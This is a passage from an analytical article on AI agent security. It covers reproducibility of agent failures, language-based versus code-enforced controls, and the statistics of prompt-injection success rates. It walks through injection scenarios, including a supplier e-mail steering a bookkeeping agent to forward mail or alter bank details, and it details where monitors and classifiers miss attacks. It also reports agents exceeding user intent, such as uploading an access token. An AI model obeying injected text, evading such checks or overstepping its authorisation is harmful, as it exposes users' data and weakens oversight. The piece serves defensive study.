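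On one Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. SGLang's also did in one configuration. In another, it matched only 3 of 384 pairs in a test that compared scores from generating a text with scores from reading the same text back. On a small Gemma 3 model, both programs' deterministic modes had mismatches in every category of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so a developer who checked the list would have had some warning. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change a token, and Qin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a bug for the intended use. Their server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

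A developer who runs an open model can now get repeatable outputs, but should test for them on the exact model and settings in use. Most people who test commercial agents can't do this because they don't run the server. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was used mostly for debugging and verification, and suggested that its cost might be the reason.

### Changes around the model

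Even a deterministic server gives the same output only when the model and the text are both the same. If the tester reports the forwarding flaw in March and the vendor's engineer tries it in April, the model or the text may have changed.

The provider may have replaced the model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time. The company offers a seed setting and returns a "system fingerprint", a label for tracking changes in the service's underlying configuration. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, the engineer knows that the configuration has changed, but not how or whether the change affects the flaw. New drivers and software libraries can also alter the model's arithmetic.

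A provider can also retire a version. After that, nobody outside the company can run it, and the tester's only evidence is what she recorded while it was available. This is less of a problem with open models, because anyone can keep a copy. The same goes for conventional software, since a researcher can usually install an old release of Django years later.

The vendor controls the standing instructions and may edit them every week. A new sentence about an unrelated feature becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it can shift the scores of every later token. The vendor may also have added a filter that blocks the tester's e-mail before the agent reads it, in which case the engineer will fail to reproduce the flaw even though the agent hasn't changed. If the filter is a language model, its decisions can vary as well.

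Memory can make one run affect the next. Suppose the agent saves a note during an early attempt, saying that the supplier's address belongs to the company's accountant. It may then be more likely to forward mail to that address on every later attempt. The tester would see a few failures followed by many successes, and an average over all her runs would describe neither the agent with the note nor the agent without it. Restoring the account between runs prevents this, but only if she knows the notes exist and can delete them.

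Web pages and other tool results change between runs even when the testers change nothing. A search may return the same pages in a different order, or a slow website may time out, so the agent tries another one. The harness can record these results and replay them in a later run. This works only while the agent keeps making the same tool calls, because the harness has no recorded result for a new call.

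Changes of this sort don't show up as variation between runs when a tester does all her runs in one afternoon. A hundred runs on the same day may all use the same model version and instructions, so they can give a very precise estimate of a failure rate that no longer applies a week later. To detect the change, the tester would have to repeat some runs on other days rather than add more on the same day, and include some harmless control tasks to see whether the agent's general behaviour had shifted.

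### How differences add up over a task

An agent's task usually takes several steps, each with a new run of the model on a longer text. Suppose a recorded attack took five steps: the agent read the supplier's e-mail, searched the mailbox, opened a message, copied its contents and sent them. If each step has a 90% chance of matching the recording, provided that all the earlier steps matched, the chance that the whole run repeats is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance falls to about 35% for ten steps and 12% for twenty.

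A vendor who tries the attack once has a 41% chance of seeing the agent act differently, even though each step is quite reliable. The agent might still do something unsafe, such as opening and forwarding a different message, or filing the invoice first and then obeying the supplier. The chance of repeating the same sequence of steps is 59%, so the chance that the agent breaks the rule in some way is at least 59%.

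The same arithmetic can help the attacker. The supplier's text stays in the sequence after the agent reads it, so the model processes it again at every later step. If the agent has a 10% chance of starting to follow the supplier's request at each of five steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 41%. A developer who tests only the step where the agent first reads the e-mail would measure a 10% risk and miss most of the risk in a longer task.

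Small differences in the arithmetic can also change what the model reads. When two candidate words are nearly tied, such a difference can change one word of a search query, and the search may then return different messages, giving the model substantially different text. Making the server deterministic removes this source of divergence, but runs can still differ if new messages reach the mailbox between them.

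### The dispute over deterministic inference

A harness that stores tokens can already replay what an agent did. A deterministic server can also reproduce the model's scores at every token, so the developer can see whether forwarding scored far higher than filing or the two were nearly tied. She can also change one sentence in the standing instructions and rerun the agent, knowing that any difference in the output comes from her edit and not from other customers' requests.

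If an edit changes an agent's behaviour in one test, the content of the edit may not be the reason. Suppose a tester adds a warning about suppliers and the agent stops forwarding mail. If the agent's original choice was a near-tie, changing the greeting might have had the same effect. To find out whether the warning itself works, the tester has to try it on many versions of the e-mail and compare it with edits that ought to make no difference.

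A repeatable result doesn't show how the agent will respond to similar inputs. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, running the supplier's e-mail 100 times gives the same answer every time, so it provides no more evidence than running it once. The agent that had a 20% chance of forwarding at temperature 1 now looks safe on the original wording, but a modest rewording could make it fail every time. At temperature 1, the tester would have seen about 20 failures in 100 runs.

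Joshi and colleagues make a similar security argument in *Stochastic CHAOS*, which opposes making deterministic inference the norm. They regard a language model as a probability distribution over possible texts and argue that one fixed output per prompt hides most of what matters about it. They report that safety tests with a single deterministic output underestimate the risk, because rare harmful responses appear only when researchers take many samples and vary the prompts. They add that determinism makes an attack dependable once someone has found it. That seems most relevant to jailbreaks, where the attacker may control nearly all of the text. The supplier can't control the bookkeeper's request or the rest of the mailbox, so an e-mail that worked once might still fail on the next attempt, even with deterministic inference.

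One study tested the robustness of 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers reworded the test questions in several ways and divided the accuracy on the altered questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Anthropic's Claude, this ratio was between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding. But the sampling figures come from a majority vote over ten answers, while greedy decoding had only one, so some of the advantage may come from voting. The tasks also didn't involve attacks on agents.

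The paper's strictest category, bitwise determinism, also excludes sampling by definition. But SGLang and vLLM both support repeatable sampling with a seed, so a researcher could draw ten varied answers on a deterministic server and reproduce them all later. The objection to judging a model by one greedy answer is a good one, but it doesn't apply to batch-invariant kernels.

Thinking Machines Lab objects to the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic. Developers who think this way may dismiss a small numerical difference that is really a bug. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this, since they call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing, but they object to using such modes as the default for deployment and evaluation.

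The two approaches work fairly well together for investigating the forwarding flaw. The tester could run her e-mail 100 times on a deterministic server, using a different seed each time and recording it. The vendor could then replay any of the 20 failures exactly, if it still had the same model and a copy of her mailbox. The vendor would need to try new seeds and new wordings to find out how the agent responds to e-mails that nobody has sent yet.

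## Security controls written in natural language

A deterministic server would make the bookkeeper's agent repeat its mistakes exactly, but the model might still break the rule against sending mail outside the company, because that rule is only written in natural language. A control enforced in code, unlike this one, would hold even if an attacker could choose the output of every model in the system.

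### Sorting the controls of a real agent

The clearest language controls are trained refusals and rules in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. In both cases, the model that does the work also determines whether the rule applies. Filters and approvals that rely on a second model are language controls too, because that model also has to interpret text. Code-enforced controls include permissions, fixed allowlists of approved tools or commands, and sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses a program can reach.

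Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines both kinds. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent can work without asking the user to approve each step. A fixed allowlist permits tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and another rule permits edits to files inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that labels each action as authorised by the user or not. The harness blocks actions labelled unauthorised. A separate probe scans the web pages and files that the agent reads. When the probe detects something that looks like an injection, the harness adds a warning but still passes the material to the agent.

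| Control | What makes the decision | What happens next | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the standing instructions | The agent's model | The model follows the rule or ignores it | Language |
| Trained refusal | The agent's model | The model refuses or complies | Language |
| Claude Code's injection probe | An automated detector | The agent's model reads a warning | Language |
| Claude Code's action classifier | A second model | The harness blocks the action | Language |
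| Recipient check, sandbox or fixed allowlist | Ordinary code | The harness blocks the action | Code-enforced |

The action classifier is a second model whose decisions are enforced by ordinary code. An attacker who has misled the agent's model still has to get a bad action past the classifier. But the classifier can also be wrong, and if it approves a bad action, the code allows it.

Knowing whether a control is enforced by code or written in natural language helps predict how it will fail, but not how often. A code-enforced rule can be useless if someone configures it badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules for allowing shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python script, which amounts to allowing nearly anything.

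Human approval doesn't fit neatly into either kind. The harness always pauses for approval, but this protects the user only if someone reads the request. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A language control can evidently outperform a tired person, although the study may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than a developer with a real project.

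### The guard model at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers at the security conference DEF CON looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A guard model called WildGuard checked for harmful requests and responses. When it flagged one, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

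This returned the final decision to the model the attacker was trying to influence. Suppose a guard model catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the main model will comply with any that get through. If the software gives a fixed refusal to the requests the guard model catches, ten requests succeed. If it instead prompts the main model to refuse them, and the main model does so nine times out of ten, another nine succeed, making 19, even though the guard model is just as accurate.

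The organisers discovered the setting while processing reports. McGregor and colleagues write that it was more permissive than expected and made OLMo more susceptible to jailbreaks, though they don't give a figure. They add that many of the reports directly or indirectly reflected it. The participants hadn't been told, so a hacker with a successful jailbreak couldn't know whether WildGuard had missed the request or OLMo had ignored the instruction to refuse. Developers would have to retrain or adjust a guard model that misses requests, but they could fix the other failure with a few lines of code that replace the second prompt with a fixed refusal.

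When Claude Code's injection probe raises an alarm, it only adds text for the agent's model to read, much as in the OLMo arrangement. Anthropic presumably chose a warning because false alarms would otherwise stop the agent from reading harmless web pages. Unlike the OLMo arrangement, Claude Code also has the action classifier, which can block any action the agent takes after ignoring the warning.

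### The argument that language controls can't be complete

A better guard model with a fixed refusal would have stopped more attacks on OLMo. The argument against language controls is that no such improvement can stop every attack. A complete control would prevent every violation and still let the agent do its job. The second condition rules out an agent that is secure only because it refuses everything.

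The argument has five premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text.
2. No formal grammar marks which parts are instructions.
3. The same request can take an unlimited number of wordings.
4. Training covers only a sample of those wordings.
5. An adaptive attacker can search the rest.

If all five premises are true, developers can't rule out a wording that gets past the control, and an attacker has a way to look for one. The premises don't prove that such a wording exists, or that anyone will find it with reasonable effort. There is also a serious objection to each premise.

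### One stream without a grammar

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual design as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the untrusted data, and ‖ means joining them end to end. English has no grammar like SQL's to mark where the instructions end. An invoice that asks for payment within 30 days contains an instruction that the bookkeeper wants the agent to take into account. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception of people, more than crude attempts to override a prompt.

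Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn these two premises into mathematics. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If a detector has only the model's internal numbers to go on, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

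error = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

For single tokens, overlap is certain but not very interesting, since a word like "the" could come from anyone. The numbers deeper in the model also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. They support the assumption with measurements on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in which system prompts and user messages became easier to tell apart in the early layers, then somewhat harder again towards the last layer. This is reasonable evidence about one small model, but it doesn't establish the error rate for others.

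One objection is that developers can mark untrusted text. David C mentions a Microsoft finding that marking the data sections of a prompt makes injection harder, and says that even putting outside content in XML tags can help. Pant and colleagues reply that an outsider can forge a tag, because the tag is also made of tokens. This reply isn't decisive, because a careful harness can remove forged tags from incoming text, much as a web application removes control characters.

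Researchers have also put the mark inside the model, where attackers cannot forge it by writing text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites two such methods. One adds a learned signal to each token's embedding to show how much authority its source has. The other rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word produces different numbers in an instruction than in an e-mail. These methods largely undercut the premise that nothing marks which text is an instruction and which is data.

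Marking untrusted text doesn't settle what the model should do with it. A bookkeeper's agent needs the supplier's e-mail to affect its behaviour, because the amount and the due date come from there. A mark can show that a stranger supplied an account number, but the model still has to learn when a stranger's account number is acceptable. Pant and colleagues treat the rotation method as an escape from their theorem, but this seems to conflict with their own point that untrusted text still enters the model's decisions even when its position is known perfectly. Complete separation would need something stronger, such as a model in which untrusted text cannot reach the part that chooses actions, or a code-enforced control that decides permissions outside the model.

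### Many wordings and few actions

A filter that reads incoming text has to recognise every wording of an attack. A separate classifier can avoid much of this problem by examining the agent's actions, since many differently worded e-mails might all lead to the same tool call, such as sending a message to an outside address.

Claude Code's action classifier uses this approach and reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the web pages and files the agent read, so an attacker's text can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that a bad action was fine. Limiting the classifier's input this way is probably the best answer to the premise about unlimited wordings.

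In Anthropic's tests, the two-stage classifier let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick first stage on its own let through only 1.8% and 6.6% of the dangerous actions, respectively, but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions by adding a second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags.

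In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The problem is therefore now to interpret the user's text rather than the attacker's. This is easier because users aren't trying to deceive the classifier, but ordinary requests are vague and no list could cover them.

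Some attacks also lead to actions that look normal. If a supplier's message gets the agent to record the wrong bank details, the tool call may look just like the filing job that the bookkeeper requested. A classifier also can't block actions it doesn't check. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, in particular because edits to project files skip the classifier. A fixed rule exempts those edits, so not all of the misses are classifier errors.

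Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so memorising examples doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Training on a sample of wordings

Training on a sample isn't necessarily a weakness, because a model can learn a general rule from examples and may apply it to wordings that weren't in its training data. Much of the work on prompt injection tries to teach models one such rule, which is to rank instructions by their source.

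Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow such a ranking. System messages from the model's provider come first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources in that order. At each step, it keeps only the responses that satisfy the current source's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores that source's instructions.

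The developer's instruction forbids the bookkeeper's agent from sending mail to outsiders. The supplier's request to forward a message conflicts with that instruction, so under the rule the agent ignores it. But the rule only resolves conflicts, and an injection doesn't have to conflict with any higher instruction. If nobody has told the agent to leave bank details alone, the rule as written would let it change them at a supplier's request. OpenAI's models may well be more cautious in practice.

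During training, another model wrote conflicting messages and tested them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, so the examples became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Guo and colleagues chose simple tasks, such as keeping a number secret, so that a short program could grade each answer. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden. When they left these requests out, GPT-5-Mini's average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613 because it refused too much.

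The training generalised beyond its examples. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the model went from resisting 44% of a fixed internal set of prompt injections to resisting all of them. The fixed set missed some remaining weaknesses, since human testers who could revise their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Their success rate fell to 7.1% when a second model also checked the answers.

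Other models may follow a ranking much less reliably. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies* cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites a 2025 finding by Geng and colleagues that a claim of expertise or similar authority could override the ranking.

### What the proofs establish

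Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of such training can provide a guarantee. They define a security property that applies to decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool. If s is the trusted text, and u and u′ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning, the property requires

C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

where C gives the probabilities of the possible decisions. In other words, rewording a request or putting it in a different encoding shouldn't change whether the agent acts on it. Training checks a finite number of texts, and there are infinitely many ways to express the same meaning, so good behaviour on the training texts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

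That much is sound, but Pant and colleagues also make the stronger claim that perfect prevention is impossible. An agent that refuses everything satisfies their equation. So does an agent that obeys every supplier however the request is worded, though it is not secure. The property is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. In their experiment, two small models refused the harmful request under all five types of attack, although the wording and length of the refusals changed.

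*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and always gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Because it leaves unchanged a series of safe prompts that come closer and closer to the borderline of safety, it must also leave the borderline prompt unchanged, and so can't make it any safer. The theorem is limited to wrappers that never make sudden changes, so it doesn't cover a classifier that rejects prompts. The prompt that gets through is also only on the borderline, so it needn't be very harmful.

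Finite testing can't guarantee the behaviour of ordinary software either, but a developer could read the code for the bank account's lock and see that it worked for every order of the two withdrawals. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way and show that it will handle every wording correctly. At most, the evidence shows that developers have no way to establish that a language control is complete, even if it is.

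### How often attacks still succeed

Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than fixed attacks do in tests. However, finding a working attack this way takes many attempts, and a vendor can make repeated attempts harder. Claude Code stops and consults the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack. These measures help less when the agent is a public product, since an attacker can practise on a private copy before sending anything to the victim.

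Recent safeguards have lowered attack success rates by very different amounts. Anthropic published results for Opus 4.5 in a browser, and VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of coding agents that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without an automatic reviewer.

| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Fewer safeguards | More safeguards |
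|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Successful attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, coding agent | Successful attempts | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the attacks and settings differ. The results for Opus 4.6 also show how much the setting matters, since all 200 attack attempts failed when it worked in a constrained coding environment.

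The results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, are the best evidence against pessimism about prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

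In the commissioned comparison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models with the action classifier switched on. But the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the company's latest models without it, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to block. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and then kept them fixed. These results are good evidence that training can make known kinds of attack succeed only rarely, but weaker evidence about attackers who target the new defences. They also come mostly from a company with a commercial interest in them.

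OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Anthropic says that its classifier reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Even if only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, an attacker who sent one message to each of 10,000 similar agents would succeed about 20 times.

### Faults in what the harness trusts

Elad Meged, an engineer at the security firm Novee, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He attributes the vulnerabilities to the harness, particularly how one trust decision feeds into another. He thinks attention to the injected text is often misplaced, and told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" in every case (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*).

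In one of his examples, the harness approves a command because the command only reads information, and a later step publishes the output by default. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but together they publish private data. In Google's agent, the harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had configured, which sounds like an ordinary programming bug. In OpenAI's agent, one stage of a job could save material that the next stage accepted as trusted.

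A flaw in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, supports Meged's view even more clearly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the extension waited for a click before starting one of its nine built-in tasks but never checked that a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore start a task that read the user's mail and documents. The flaw would have existed even if the model had perfect resistance to prompt injection, because the harness presented the request to the model as coming from the user.

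Meged's own cases are more mixed. If the model had ignored the injected text, it wouldn't have proposed the first command and the chain wouldn't have started. But the chain could also start without an attacker. In one case from Anthropic's log of agents that went too far while trying to help, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. Checking where secrets are going protects against both injected text and honest mistakes, so the harness is worth repairing even if models become much harder to fool.

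When an agent's action does harm, it is useful to ask whether ordinary code could have stopped it without also stopping legitimate work. Asking whether the harness was too permissive is less useful, because every harmful action passes through the harness and the answer can always be yes. A recipient check could have prevented the forwarding flaw without blocking legitimate work, since the bookkeeper has no need to send mail to strangers from this agent. Bank details are harder to protect because suppliers do sometimes change banks. Code can hold every change until someone telephones the supplier, but it can't determine from the message which changes are honest.

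If Meged's diagnosis is right for a particular flaw, much of the conventional routine still works. A tester can report the path from the untrusted text to the harmful action, and the vendor can check it with a stored tool call and look for similar paths by reading the code. A report that contains only the successful prompt would point the vendor to the wrong place, and a filter that blocks that prompt would leave the path open to other prompts.

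If the fault lies in the model's interpretation, the vendor has no such path to close. Training and classifiers can make the failure rarer, and the vendor has to measure how often it still happens, using wordings it didn't train on. If the remaining failures are serious, the vendor also has to decide whether the agent should do the job at all.

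## Measuring a flaw that appears only some of the time

A vendor that can't remove a flaw from its model can still measure how often the flaw appears. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, usually meaning at least once. A test case is one task that the attacker tries to subvert.

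The share of attempts that succeed can differ greatly from the share of test cases in which the attack works at least once. Suppose a tester tries an e-mail attack ten times on each of ten mailboxes, and five of the 100 attempts succeed, or 5%. If all five successes came from one mailbox, the attack worked in 10% of the test cases, but if they came from five different mailboxes, it worked in 50%.

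### Twelve successes in fifty attempts

For a single test case, the natural measure is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the tester sends the bookkeeper's agent the same e-mail 50 times, restoring the account after each run, and the agent forwards a message in 12 runs. Her best estimate of the success rate is 12/50, or 24%. Another 50 runs might well produce 9 or 15 successes, even if the agent hasn't changed.

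A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. If the true rate is p, the share of successes in n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between that share and p. About 95% of the time, the distance is less than 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, p̂. Its two ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

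(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, p̂ = 0.24 and n = 50, the formula gives (0.278 ± 0.124) / 1.077, or about 14% to 37%. The tester can say that the agent fails fairly often, but not whether it fails one time in seven or one time in three. Over many such experiments, about one interval in twenty will miss the true rate.

A simpler textbook interval uses p̂ in the standard error instead of p. Here it gives 12% to 36%, which is close enough to the Wilson interval. If the agent had forwarded nothing in 50 runs, the simpler interval would be 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that 50 clean runs prove the agent safe. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 7%.

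Making the interval roughly a third as wide takes ten times as many runs. With 120 successes in 500 runs, the estimate is still 24%, and the interval narrows to about 20% to 28%.

Intervals also show why the vendor's engineer was right to suspect his test mailbox. The tester had 20 successes in 100 runs, which gives an interval of 13% to 29%, while the engineer had 4 in 100, which gives 2% to 10%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. When the engineer used a copy of the tester's mailbox, he had 18 successes in 100 runs. That gives an interval of 12% to 27%, which fits her result well.

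All this assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Many people instead keep trying until an attack works, then report one success in however many tries it took. For a flaw with a true rate of 10%, this produces an average estimate of about 26%, because a lucky success on the first or second try counts as a rate of 100% or 50%. Testers can avoid this bias by treating the first success only as a discovery and starting a new count.

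### An attacker who can keep trying

A low rate may not protect the bookkeeper if an attacker can send many e-mails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With 35 attempts, the chance is slightly above 50%.

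Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Independence fails completely on a deterministic server with a fixed seed, where 100 identical e-mails amount to one attempt. An attacker who learns from failures also breaks independence, because the chance of success rises as the attempts go on. A harness that stops the agent after several blocked actions breaks it too, by lowering that chance.

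When an attack's success rate varies between targets, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of targets that will eventually fail and hides how exposed some of them are. Suppose the attack works 4% of the time on the mailboxes of half a vendor's customers and never works on the other half. An attacker who sends 100 e-mails to one randomly chosen customer has about a 49% chance of succeeding, but the formula gives 87% if we use the average rate of 2%. If the customer is in the vulnerable half, the chance is about 98%.

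In published results, repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a test by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, according to VentureBeat. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some test cases were probably easy to attack and failed within a few attempts, while others resisted almost everything.

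If a vendor publishes only the single-attempt rate, its customers cannot work out the rate for 100 attempts. Someone has to measure that rate directly, or at least measure how much the single-attempt rate varies between test cases.

### When nothing goes wrong

Clean runs are harder to interpret than successes. If a flaw has a 1% rate, the chance of missing it in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester who stops there will miss more than a third of such flaws. To bring the chance of a miss below 5%, she needs enough runs that

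0.99ⁿ < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), which is just over 298. She needs 299 clean runs, or about 300.

The same sum works backwards. After n clean runs, the tester can ask which rates would have made that result unlikely. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Substituting this gives

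p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the tester can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit for the same count because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

When the vendor moved to a newer model, the tester's original e-mail failed in all 100 runs. By the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sent the bookkeeper 50 e-mails would have about a 78% chance of at least one success. The same calculation gives the minimum number of runs needed to test a repair.

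The rule of three applies only to attacks of the kind tested. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. If those attempts were independent and the next attacker were no better than the previous ones, the rule would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is making attacks much harder, but pointed out that 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

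### At least one success, or ten out of ten

The chance of at least one success measures a defender's exposure, since one forwarded message may be enough to harm the bookkeeper. The chance that all k attempts succeed, which is pᵏ if the attempts are independent, measures how reliable the attack is. As k grows, the chance of at least one success can only rise, while the chance that every attempt succeeds can only fall.

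| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | almost never |
| 24% | 94% | less than one in a million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost certain | 35% |
| 99% | almost certain | 90% |

If an attack succeeds half the time, a defender who expects ten attempts should assume that at least one will succeed, while an attacker who needs ten successes in a row should treat the attack as useless. An attacker who gets one chance at a valuable target will care about reliability, and so will a vendor's engineer who wants to debug the flaw. A vendor whose bounty rules require an attack to work repeatedly is also testing something closer to reliability than to exposure.

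As k grows over a large set of test cases with different success rates, the share of cases with at least one success rises toward the share in which the attack can ever work, while the share with only successes falls toward the share in which it always works.

### When the judge is wrong

The counts so far depend on the tester being able to recognise a success. For the forwarding flaw, ordinary code can do this by checking the log of sent mail. A jailbreak is harder to score, because a judge has to decide whether the model's answer is really harmful. The judge can be a person or a rule, but in large tests it is usually another language model.

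Let s be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The measured rate m is then

m = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes (s) and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes (f). If the attack works half the time, the measured rate is 46%, which is tolerable. If the attack works 1% of the time, the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. A judge's errors therefore matter most for well-defended models, where successes are rare.

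With so few apparent successes, people can read all of them and discard the false ones. Finding the successes the judge missed takes more reading because they are scattered among thousands of apparent failures. A tester who has checked a sample by hand can estimate s and f and solve the equation for p, but small errors in f will still make the answer inaccurate when p is small.

A language model used as a judge may also sample its verdict, so it can give different verdicts on the same text. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, studied the consequences in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four automated jailbreaking methods on five open models. Three had about 1 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion. The judges were the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels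 text as safe or harmful.

Researchers usually count a jailbreak as a success after one harmful verdict. Monteuuis and colleagues compared this with a stricter rule that requires ten harmful verdicts in a row. Under the stricter rule, the success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so researchers can still identify the stronger attack from single verdicts, but they can't compare percentages based on one verdict with those based on ten.

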